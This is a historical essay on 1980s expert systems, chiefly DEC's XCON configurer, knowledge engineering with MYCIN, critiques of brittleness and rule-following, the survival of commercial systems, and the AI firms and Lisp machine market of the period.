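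The constraints were many and specific. A master tape drive can control up to seven slave drives, so an order with one master and eight slaves needs an extra part, a formatter, to turn one of the slaves into a master. All the circuit boards in one mounting frame must draw their power from the same regulator, so a large frame cannot go in the middle of a box, where it would straddle two regulators. DEC offered about 420 components, and a person had to know about eight facts for each, more than 3,300 in all. Much of the knowledge about how the parts fitted together existed only in the heads of the people who did the work.

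Technical editors at the assembly plants went through each order, picked out combinations of components that would not function, and drew diagrams for the technicians. They could not keep up. *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott's history of the project, reports that about a fifth of orders arrived incomplete and that DEC had already tried several times, without success, to write a conventional program for the job.

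### One subtask, rule by rule

XCON chained forward from the components on the order. Its rules fell into groups, one for each of 84 subtasks, and a rule could apply only while its own subtask was the current one. Four of McDermott's rules for assigning power supplies run roughly as follows, with plainer names than his:

- *Order supply*: if a circuit board is in a cabinet, there is room for a power supply and none is available, add one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.
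- *Place supply*: if a board is in a cabinet, there is room for a power supply and one is available, put it in the cabinet.
- *Order regulator*: if the board is a unibus adaptor, there is room, a power supply is available but an H7101 regulator is not, add the regulator to the order.
- *Place both*: if the board is a unibus adaptor, there is room, and both a power supply and an H7101 regulator are available, put both in the cabinet.

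The unibus is a set of shared wires connecting many of the devices to the processor. Suppose XCON has just put a unibus adaptor in a cabinet, and the customer has ordered neither a power supply nor a regulator for it. Only *Order supply* applies, so XCON adds a power supply to the order. Now *Place supply* and *Order regulator* both apply. OPS4, the rule language McDermott used, prefers the more specific rule, *Order regulator*, so XCON adds a regulator. On the next cycle, *Place supply* and *Place both* apply. XCON again uses the more specific rule, *Place both*, and puts the power supply and regulator in the cabinet together. When no other rule in the group applies, a rule whose only condition is the subtask itself closes the subtask.

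Because the system preferred more specific rules, programmers could easily add exceptions. The rule *Place supply* covers the ordinary case, and they did not have to edit it when they wrote the rules for unibus adaptors.

Of XCON's 772 rules in 1980, 480 concerned configuration. McDermott described the other 292 as more general, but they had little to do with general intelligence. They printed the output, closed finished subtasks, counted things and set up empty data structures. (He admitted that the 84 for closing subtasks were, embarrassingly, unnecessary, since a single rule could do it.)

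### Match

McDermott had expected XCON to work by generate-and-test, in which a program proposes a step, checks the result and backs out if it is wrong. As he added rules, he found that the checks were unnecessary, because when a rule's conditions held, its action was acceptable and XCON did not have to undo it. He called this method match.

XCON took about 800 steps on an average order, not counting the steps that printed the diagrams. McDermott reckoned that any given rule could lead to about three others. If all three were open choices every time, the number of possible paths would be

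$$3^{800} \approx 10^{382}.$$

With rules specific enough to settle each choice, XCON followed only one of these paths.

The figure overstates the achievement. McDermott assumed that an average of three rules might come next. Over 20 sample orders he measured an average of about two, which he treated as a lower bound, and the way he had grouped the rules meant the average could not exceed eight. He was also counting the rules that might come next on any order. On a particular order most of them do not apply, and where several do, it often makes no difference which goes first. On single orders the average was only 1.2 to 1.4. The count of three therefore measures how much the work varies from order to order, and only loosely how much search XCON avoided. There was still some search to avoid, because people new to the job often made decisions in the wrong order and had to go back.

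Match works only if the available information is enough to choose an acceptable action at each step, and the decisions can be made in a sequence where each affects only later ones. XCON therefore assigned slave tape drives to masters before connecting the masters to the processor, because the number of masters affects how many adaptors the order needs.

The method did not work for placing circuit boards along the unibus. The boards should go in a sequence set by their priority and speed, but they must also fit within limits on space and power. This is a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting objects of different sizes into limited containers. Nobody knows how to solve it in general without search. XCON tried the best sequence, then a slightly worse one, then any that would fit. If all of these failed, it added another box to the order and tried again. The first attempt worked on 18 of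 the 20 sample orders. The other two took three attempts each, with each failed attempt wasting about 280 steps.

Few tasks suit a program this well. A chess player usually cannot tell from the position alone whether a move is sound, because that depends on the opponent's replies. A doctor may have to abandon a diagnosis when a test result comes back. XCON had the whole order at the start, and engineers had designed the parts to go together according to rules that other engineers could state. It also needed only an acceptable configuration, and when it ran into difficulty it could add another box at the customer's expense.

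McDermott nearly started with the PDP-11, an older DEC line that was harder to configure because it had over ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

### Eight months to build, two to test

Sam Fuller, who had left Carnegie Mellon's faculty for DEC, suggested the project. The DEC manager responsible for the problem wanted to believe it would work but would not pay for it, so McDermott offered to build a prototype first. He spent five or six days learning the job at DEC, read two manuals several times, and in about four months had a program of some 250 rules that could configure simple orders. In April 1979 he demonstrated it to about 60 people at DEC. They responded with what he called guarded enthusiasm, and DEC agreed to fund more work.

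For the next four or five months, experts at DEC reviewed XCON's output and told McDermott what was wrong with it. They had earlier assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge, but the configurations surprised them. He could usually fix a mistake by copying the rule responsible and adding a condition for the exception. The number of configuration rules nearly tripled, because XCON needed about twice as much knowledge for the special cases as for the basic job.

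In October and November 1979, DEC gave XCON the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. All but two of the resulting mistakes were in details finer than those the technical editors worked out. After each batch, McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the faults, and XCON configured the failed orders correctly on a second attempt.

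This was a weaker test than the one Yu and colleagues published for MYCIN that same year. The judges knew they were marking a program, McDermott reports no human configurations marked alongside it, and the program changed between batches. If each mistake was in a different order, the program got 38 of the 50 orders right the first time. That is 76%, and McDermott had promised DEC at least 75%. But judging a configuration is less a matter of opinion than judging a prescription, because a technician eventually has to build the machine.

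### XCON at work

DEC's plants began using XCON regularly in January 1980. By April, experts had checked its output on more than 300 further orders and rejected nine, about 3%.

Its record then got worse. From May to the end of the year, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% right before long. McDermott sorted the reports into five causes of roughly equal size: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, typing errors in the order, and complaints about configurations that were correct. By that count, about three in five reports pointed to a fault in XCON's data or rules, so the program was probably getting about a quarter of orders wrong.

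McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. That seems right, but he and three colleagues had also rewritten the program that spring in OPS5, a newer version of its language. Orders had become more complicated, and DEC was extending XCON to all its assembly plants in the United States. The 3% figure came from the earlier, easier period and from a version that DEC's plants soon stopped using.

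Some of the trouble came from the specification. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. When an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it had no use for a diagram that included parts the customer hadn't ordered. McDermott and two DEC engineers changed XCON to configure such orders a second time without the components whose prerequisites were missing.

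McDermott worried that DEC saw XCON as a program, which could in principle be finished, when it was closer to an expert. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. He was not sure any large corporation was ready to give much responsibility to a program it knew would always make mistakes.

XCON did improve. Middlesex University's course page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a secondary source, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy.

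### Growth and upkeep

McDermott estimated that bringing XCON to the point where it could replace human experts took less than one person-year, plus about three person-months of work at DEC on the component descriptions. In 1980 DEC set up a group of 12 to look after the system. Three collected data on components, five maintained and extended the program, three worked out how the rest of the company should use it, and one managed the others. New programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5.

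Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the handover from DEC's side. Most of the group were engineers without AI expertise, and none knew the rule language. They needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. Polit lists five steps in building an expert system, from recognising the problem to maintaining the result, and considers maintenance probably the most expensive.

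The counts below for 1979 and 1980 are McDermott's, and the next two are Polit's. The last is from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| When | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for DEC's test |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After the rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all US assembly plants |
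| About a year after the handover began | about 1,000 | DEC takes over maintenance |
| Polit's article, from a 1983 talk | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 systems made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

The number of rules in the table falls only once, when McDermott rewrote the program, partly because adding rules one at a time had left it full of redundancies. He cut about 150 rules by removing duplicates and finding more general versions, and expected that XCON would need another rewrite at some point. The later growth came partly from new tasks. In the second half of 1980, the second configuration of incomplete orders added about 50 rules, special instructions for large customers about 100, and laying out the equipment on the customer's floor another 100. Knowledge missing from the earlier version accounted for about 100 more.

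By 1987, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year, or about 12 every working day. DEC kept bringing out new products, so XCON would soon have become useless without these updates. Soloway and colleagues reported that it still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change, and that DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, for writing its successor. Wright (1993) likewise cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and says the most serious drawback of the approach was the effort needed to keep the rules current, consistent and valid.

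### DEC's other systems

XCON's success changed attitudes inside DEC and gave the company a reputation as a leader in AI, which Polit found somewhat ironic. Carnegie Mellon went on to build XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components to suit a customer's needs and passed the order to XCON. DEC again had to train people to maintain the system, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second one. Another system, XSITE, helped customers prepare a room for their new computer. Other groups at DEC worked on chip design, the diagnosis of hardware faults, education and office automation.

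These groups competed for the few trained AI specialists and could not agree on common tools. DEC set up a team of four AI professionals to build systems for other departments. The team produced two successful systems, one for chip design and one for fault diagnosis, but it depended on the other departments' budgets, which favoured quick projects. DEC then created an AI Technology Center to coordinate the work and began to train its own maintainers. The programs existed partly because experts were scarce, but engineers needed about a year's training to maintain them, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

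### What it saved

The most quoted figure is $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the later 1980s, states it as fact and also claims that XCON configured almost every DEC computer. The Middlesex page gives the same figure, saying only that someone "reckoned" it. The estimate presumably came from DEC, since nobody else had the accounts, but neither source explains how it was calculated or whether it is net of upkeep costs.

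The other figure, $40 million, has weaker support. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a blog post written long after the events, gives it for XCON in 1986 without a source. The two figures may differ in scope. By the end of the decade XCON was one of several such programs, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a ten-year retrospective by members of DEC's team, covers a core set of configuration systems. Someone could have estimated the savings from all of them, and later writers could have credited the total to XCON. That is a guess, and $25 million is the better figure to use until somebody traces the source of the $40 million.

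Order volumes give a rough check on the $25 million figure. If XCON processed 80,000 orders in the seven years to 1986, it averaged about 11,400 a year, and the saving comes to about $2,200 an order. Even if 1986 was three times as busy as the average year, the saving is over $700 an order. Unless technical editors spent days on each order, their wages cannot account for most of that, and the rest would have to come from mistakes that DEC avoided. XCON could catch mistakes early, because DEC's sales offices had begun to run it on the day a customer ordered, and six to nine months could pass before assembly. A missing part is much cheaper to deal with on the day of the order than when the computer is half built.

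Neither McDermott nor Polit says what XCON cost to maintain. Assuming each person cost DEC $100,000 a year with overheads, the original group of 12 would have cost $1.2 million a year, while the quoted saving of $25 million would have paid for 250 people. The group surely grew as the rules multiplied, but XCON probably saved more than it cost even if the true saving was half the quoted figure.

This is good evidence for the narrow claim in XCON's case, but weaker evidence that an expert system would be worth buying for the next company. DEC spread the upkeep over thousands of orders a year, while a company whose experts handled a few hundred cases might have had nearly as many rules to maintain. Carnegie Mellon developed the prototype before DEC committed any money, and the Pentagon's research agency had paid for the rule language. The task was also unusually well suited to rules, and McDermott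 attributed the project's survival partly to luck. Yet according to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that companies could look to in judging what the technology was worth.

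## Getting expertise into rules, and keeping it current

Other companies that wanted to put a specialist's skill into a program needed a knowledge engineer, who interviewed experts and turned what they knew into rules, as McDermott had done at DEC. This work accounted for much of the cost of an expert system and continued for as long as anyone used the system.

### From interview to rule

At the start, the knowledge engineer usually knows little about the subject, and the expert knows little about programs. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, describes helping the expert organise the subject as the hardest part of the job. The two have to name the important concepts and agree on how they are related. The words a specialist uses with a beginner are probably too loose for a program that has to perform well.

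Asking experts to list their rules does not work very well. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised watching them solve real problems, since this brings out knowledge that a description can miss. UT Austin's course notes *Getting Knowledge From Expert* suggest videotaping the expert and noting the order in which they ask for information, a clue to their strategy. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper-handling parts of copiers, wrote more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before they wrote any code. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly. Wherever they got stuck, they had found a step that the experts took without mentioning it.

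Entering a rule was easy by comparison. In the 1974 version of MYCIN, a builder typed NR for "new rule" and then each condition in near-English. In one rule, if the organism was a gram-negative rod, was anaerobic, came from the blood, and probably entered the body through the gut, then it was *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN translated the rule into Lisp and then back into English so that the builder could check it.

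Once there were enough rules to run, the work became a loop:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the answers still hold.
4. If an old answer has gone wrong, the two of them discuss it and start again.
5. The expert tries the program on new cases until it makes a mistake.
6. After a mistake they start again, and after a long run of new cases without one they stop.

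A medical case in UT Austin's *Interaction with Expert* illustrates one trip round the loop. The patient was a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. The program's leading diagnosis was lung cancer, with a certainty factor of 0.81, but she had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The doctor working with the engineers agreed that her symptoms fitted lung cancer, but said that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. They added rules against certain cancers in young patients. Under MYCIN's arithmetic, a rule with a factor of -0.9 would bring the 0.81 down to

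$$\frac{0.81-0.9}{1-0.81} \approx -0.47.$$

The doctor had always known that teenagers hardly ever get lung cancer, but few people would think to mention it until a program had diagnosed a teenager with the disease.

### The bottleneck

The complaint that getting expertise into rules held everything else up goes back to Dendral. In its earliest version, even the atomic weight of carbon was part of a Lisp function, and a programmer had to edit the function to add an element. Moving such facts into tables made them trivial to change but did not help anyone decide what a chemist knows. By 1982, Feigenbaum was calling knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence.

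XCON's history gives a rough measure of the effort. McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules after four months, or about three for each working day. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC and Carnegie Mellon then needed over 50 person-years to turn the early system into the product of 1986, and added some 2,500 rules along the way, or about one per person each week. The comparison is a little unfair because the later work also included revising old rules and other tasks, such as rewriting the rule language to run faster, but a company had to pay for all of it. Nearly half of the new rules improved how the system did its original job, with a little under 40% making major refinements and another 10% minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% with additions such as floor layouts.

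DEC could afford it. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that XCON repaid its development cost every few months. That fits the quoted saving of $25 million a year if a person-year cost about $100,000.

In 1982, estimates of the work needed to build an early expert system ranged from 20 to 50 person-years, and the figure for newer systems seemed to be falling towards five. Training an engineer or computer scientist as a knowledge engineer took another one or two years.

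Researchers tried to shorten the process by letting experts enter and correct rules themselves. The best-known attempt was TEIRESIAS, a program built around MYCIN's rules. When MYCIN got a case wrong, TEIRESIAS helped the expert find the faulty rule. If a new rule lacked a condition that similar rules usually had, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. MYCIN's builders judged the experiment highly successful, but the infectious-disease specialists never used the complete program routinely.

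*Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, the chapter of the MYCIN book on TEIRESIAS, treats knowledge acquisition as a transfer of information from the expert. Bobrow and colleagues thought this was wrong. The engineer has to decide how deeply to represent the subject, which cases the rules should cover and where they stop applying, and an expert has usually not settled any of this beforehand. "Knowledge is an artifact, worthy of design," they wrote. MYCIN's builders came to a similar view, admitting that they had underestimated the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base and how much an expert needs to know about the whole program.

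A knowledge base also depended on the choice of expert. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers in oil wells. Late in the project, the builders learned that the expert behind the first knowledge base worked in a very different style from many of his colleagues. The program also shows the limits of shells. The inference engine took up only about 8% of its memory, compared with 22% for the knowledge base and 42% for the user interface, so a company that bought an inference engine still had most of the program to write.

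### When a new rule changes an old answer

Overlapping evidence was one reason an expert could not safely write a MYCIN rule without looking at the others. Experts also found it hard to choose a certainty factor until they had compared the new rule with similar ones, and a rule's effect depended on how the engine would use it.

Two of the heating rules show the difficulty. *Boiler out* applies when the radiators are cold and the pilot light is out, and *Gas company* then applies if the cooker will not light either. Suppose the engine chains forward, prefers the rule with the most conditions (much as XCON's did), and stops at its first recommendation. The morning after a gale, a householder reports that the radiators are cold, the pilot light is out and the cooker will not light. The engine applies *Boiler out* and then *Gas company*, and gives the right advice.

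Then a heating engineer points out that wind often blows out pilot lights, and the knowledge engineer adds a rule:

- *Gale*: if the radiators are cold, the pilot light is out and there was a gale last night, recommend relighting the pilot.

The new rule works on the case that the heating engineer had in mind. But when the knowledge engineer reruns the old case, *Gale* and *Boiler out* both qualify in the first cycle. *Gale* has three conditions and *Boiler out* has two, so the engine applies *Gale*, tells the householder to relight a pilot that has no gas, and stops. It never reaches *Gas company*, although nobody has changed that rule. The knowledge engineer can fix this by adding a condition to *Gale* that the cooker lights normally. So whoever writes *Gale* has to know about *Gas company*, although the two rules have no condition in common.

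An engineer can read every rule in a system of four or five. A system of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs of rules, and XCON's 6,200 rules in 1987 made about 19 million. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which ones do interact. Most customers faced this problem on a smaller scale. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, says that a good commercial product could comfortably handle hundreds of rules and that only a few expert systems had thousands.

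Programs could find some of the faults. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. In one example, the dose of a drug depended on three conditions, which made eight possible situations: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. After the builders added one rule and deleted another, the checker found two rules that duplicated each other, two that gave different doses in the same situation, and two situations that no rule covered.

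Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible, such as a pregnant man, so the checker could only list suspected faults for an expert to judge. It also required values to be certain, as they were in ONCOCIN but not in MYCIN. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a similar program, CHECK, which also looked for circular rules and for conditions that could never hold. Neither program checked whether a rule was true, so a complete and consistent set of rules could still prescribe a wrong or outdated dose.

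Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and XCON's figures support this. Its first version took less than one person-year of work, and more than 50 person-years followed. Updating is no use, though, if the equipment that the rules cover is replaced. Xerox spent three months on a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that took up 30 to 50% of the repair group's resources. The project then paused for three months, and by the time it resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board.

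### Brittleness

Test cases catch mistakes on the kinds of problem the builders thought to include. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) was concerned with the problems they had not thought of. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. A brittle program can fail badly, often without warning, on a case just outside what its rules cover.

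In his example, MYCIN is told that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up.

McCarthy linked such failures to the limits of what MYCIN could represent. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Its rules went from findings to a treatment, with no account of what would happen to the patient next, so nobody could ask it what might go wrong if they gave a patient penicillin, or when the patient would be ready to go home.

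MYCIN handled bacteria missing from its knowledge base better than it handled cholera. If a user entered one, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished, it replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. Cholera was more dangerous because the knowledge base contained the organism's name but almost nothing else that mattered about the disease. A knowledge engineer could easily have added a rule about replacing fluids, but only after someone noticed the gap, and that rule would not have filled the gaps nobody had noticed.

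McCarthy doubted that production rules could hold common sense. His example was the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. People can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A production rule contains a fact only as a step in one particular procedure, so each of these uses would need its own rule. Bobrow and colleagues called common-sense knowledge a "tar pit" and advised builders to avoid tasks that depend mostly on it or that require understanding English or people's intentions. They thought the best tasks took an expert an hour or two. Cyc, a project to write down common sense, was the most ambitious attempt to solve this problem.

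McCarthy made this criticism as a friend of the field, which he had helped found. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers, some said yes, if somebody kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable, because it could not recognize its own limitations. His single case doesn't show how often expert systems failed like this in practice. But even in the middle of the boom, he did not think a good expert system was a small general intelligence. In the abstract of a related talk, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he said that many impressive and useful programs need little common sense, but that general intelligence requires it.

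### Do experts follow rules?

McCarthy still hoped that people could write down common sense in a better notation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI in a 1965 paper for RAND, thought a better notation would not be enough. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, argued that experts mostly do not follow rules.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages of skill. A novice driver follows rules that require no judgement, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things hard to define, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan to avoid being overwhelmed by everything there is to notice. A proficient driver sees at a glance what matters but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert, who has met thousands of similar situations, usually just sees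 what to do. If this is right, a knowledge engineer who presses an expert for rules will mostly get the ones the expert learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program built from those rules might become competent but never expert.

Part of their evidence was an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own. If Kaplan is typical, this is good evidence that a master can play well with little conscious calculation. It is much weaker evidence that masters use no rules, since people speak grammatically without consciously applying grammar. The experiment also doesn't settle whether a program has to work the way an expert does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, with nothing much like his intuition.

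Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional, which contradicts the brothers' view that rules can produce no more than competence. MYCIN is his best evidence, because it did about as well as Stanford's specialists in the blinded test. XCON also did very well in the end, but it needed thousands of rules, and they kept changing. In the MYCIN test, a person had already read the patient's records and decided what to include in the summary. Part of a specialist's skill is noticing what is worth writing down, and the test did not measure that.

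The Dreyfuses' claims about what experts can say hold up better. DEC's experts had left out much of the knowledge XCON needed, and the doctor in the lung cancer case could correct the program at once but had not volunteered the rule. Yet both programs improved because the experts could state the missing knowledge once they saw a mistake. The record supports the brothers' account of why interviews are slow, and it supports Feigenbaum on how well a program can do on a narrow task once that slow work is done. It offers little evidence on whether the method would extend to everything people know, which is where the two sides disagreed most.

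### What happened to the systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s. He started from a catalogue of applications compiled in 1987 and gathered detailed information on an important subset through a telephone survey. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year. The catalogue covered commercial applications, so it probably left out projects that failed earlier, and the survival rate for everything companies started was presumably lower.

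Gill found that technical or economic failure did not explain most of the short lives. The most important reasons seemed to be managerial. Users did not accept the systems, companies could not keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the programs did not work, but the managerial problems were partly tied to the technology. Losing a developer does far more damage when nobody else knows how several hundred rules interact. A comparison with ordinary business software of the same age is missing, and some of that software must also have been abandoned when its authors left.

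*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 business expert systems in use, and 97% of the papers it drew on had appeared since 1986. These figures don't show that the systems lasted, because people publish articles about systems that have just gone into service and seldom about retiring them. Companies could easily have been introducing many new systems while most of the older ones fell out of use.

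Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds a reason why users might not have minded losing them. The problem an expert system solved was often only a small part of a professional's job. His example is diagnosis, which is a small part of a doctor's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of the working day, a program that did all of it instantly would free only that tenth, and answering MYCIN's 50 or 60 questions would have used up some of the time saved. He also notes that when several airline staff handle one reservation over several days, the essential technology is the database, and any AI has to fit around it.

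Senator gives no measurements, and time saved is not the only thing that matters. Configuring an order was a small part of making a computer, but DEC's customers paid only after their machines were working, so one missing part could delay payment for the whole system.

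## The companies, the Lisp machines and the collapse of their market

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built XCON for DEC. Companies without such a partner could buy the tools, computers or labour for building expert systems from new firms. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, studied thirteen AI companies using the business press, a history of the industry and more than twenty interviews. Many of the people she interviewed were explaining why their own companies had struggled, so the prices and revenues she reports are more reliable than their explanations.

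### Shells, advice and finished programs

Four software firms got most of the attention, and people in the business called them the Gang of Four, after the Chinese political faction. Edward Feigenbaum and three colleagues started IntelliCorp in 1980 to sell software to genetic engineers, and the company moved into shells when that market proved small. In 1981 Feigenbaum was also one of about twenty Stanford researchers who founded Teknowledge. Four Carnegie Mellon scientists, including XCON's designer John McDermott, set up the Carnegie Group in 1983. Inference, which began near Los Angeles in 1979, was the only one of the four without strong ties to a leading AI laboratory.

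Their best-known products were shells. IntelliCorp's shell, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE), cost $60,000 and ran on Lisp machines. The price of a Lisp machine from Symbolics, the leading maker, fell from $140,000 to $40,000 over six years. Even at the lowest price, equipping one programmer with KEE and a Symbolics machine cost $100,000, not counting the work of writing rules. Teknowledge's M.1, which came out in 1984, ran on a personal computer and cost $12,000. Teknowledge also sold a more powerful shell for workstations, S.1, but the two were incompatible, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite their rules for S.1.

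A shell is hard to demonstrate because it has no knowledge until the customer supplies some. Teknowledge's salesmen, several of them straight out of business school, showed companies a program called the Wine Advisor, which chose a wine to go with a meal. Software Memories, whose author was an analyst and had helped Teknowledge raise money, reports that the program had about 40 rules. When the analyst suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge said it lacked the resources. He later thought he should have taken this as a warning about how hard the technology was to use.

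Customers found it hard to build expert systems. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships in the skill, at about three times the usual price of training, but it was much harder to teach than the company had expected. IntelliCorp's own engineers built most of the successful KEE systems or worked closely on them. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. This was a problem for firms backed by venture capital, because each additional consulting job needed another team, while extra copies of a program cost almost nothing to make. Phillips describes investors pressing for more products while customers needed more help.

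Large companies bought shares in the vendors as well as their software. In 1984, General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge, and DEC paid $2 million for 10% of the Carnegie Group. Ford put about $14 million into Inference the next year, partly as contracts to develop systems for approving credit and designing brakes. Some of the vendors' revenue therefore came from their own shareholders, which makes it weaker evidence of what ordinary customers would pay. Most of the Carnegie Group's work was custom projects for its partners, and by 1991 outside investors owned 55% of the company.

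A few firms sold finished programs instead. Applied Expert Systems (Apex) wrote PlanPower, which helped financial planners advise clients on investments and taxes. Palladian put the expertise of professors at MIT's business school into a program for evaluating capital projects and charged $95,000 for it. Inference built the Authorizer's Assistant for American Express, which helped staff decide whether to approve a credit-card purchase. The first prototype took six months and had 520 rules. According to a Forbes column, productivity gains alone gave American Express a return of 45 to 67% a year.

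Much of the activity was inside large companies. Senator lists IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors among those that developed systems for their own use. The chemical company DuPont was one of four that paid for and tested KBMS, a shell that Artificial Intelligence Corporation released in 1988. Such work left little public record. Software Memories describes a small conference in 1984 where a speaker from United Airlines said that a pricing system built in-house was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The analyst who tells the story assumed that the speaker had misspoken, though others in the room thought he was serious. United did not let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time.

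### Computers built for one language

Most of the early shells were written in Lisp, and Lisp ran badly on ordinary computers. The language stores everything as lists, including its own programs. Each item in a list takes up a node, which holds two addresses, one for the item and one for the rest of the list. On the PDP-10, a DEC computer common in AI laboratories, a node fitted neatly into one 36-bit word, with 18 bits for each address. But 18 bits can distinguish only

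$$2^{18} = 262{,}144$$

places in memory, and a large expert system could need several times that.

Lisp also lets a program change the type and size of its data while running. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions to check the type of each item, and more for garbage collection, which means finding memory that the program no longer needs. In 1974, Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, researchers at MIT's AI laboratory, began designing a computer with hardware for this kind of work. *Symbolics, Inc*, a student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues on the leading maker of Lisp machines, reproduces a comparison from Knight's thesis. A short program for calculating factorials took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on Knight's machine.

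The Lisp machine also gave each programmer a whole computer, at a time when programmers usually shared one through a text-only terminal. It had windows, a mouse and a graphical display. Programmers could pause a running program, change it and let it continue, which suited people who were adding rules and watching what happened.

By 1980, Xerox, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were asking for copies of MIT's Lisp machine. MIT did not want to manufacture them, and two companies took up the design. Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) hoped to fund its growth from its own profits. It sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, but by the end of 1983 it had sold only 23, all built by hand. Symbolics took venture capital early and hired most of the MIT laboratory's programmers. Its main machine, the 3600, was late, but by Knight's account the company eventually built between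 one and two thousand of them.

Larger companies followed. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983, became frustrated with LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and introduced its own Lisp machine, the Explorer, in 1984. The next year it signed a three-year contract to supply the computer maker Sperry with $42 million worth of Explorers. Xerox sold the cheapest machines, at $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985. Perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes existed by 1988. Even at an average price of $70,000, total sales would have been less than $500 million over eight years.

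### How big the market was

Estimates for 1985 differ by more than a factor of ten because they count different things.

| Estimate | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $74 million | 1985 | Sales of expert systems (Phillips, from the business press) |
| $85 million | 1985 | Sales of Lisp hardware (Phillips) |
| $200 million | 1986 | Sales of dedicated Lisp machines (Phillips) |
| About $400 million | Late 1980s | Revenue of the AI industry, apparently averaged over several counts (Phillips) |
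| About $1 billion | 1985 | Investment in expert systems (Senator) |

Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year. But the 1986 figure for Lisp machines can be checked against Symbolics' accounts. It gives the company 58% of the $200 million, or $116 million, and the accounts show revenue of $114 million for fiscal 1986.

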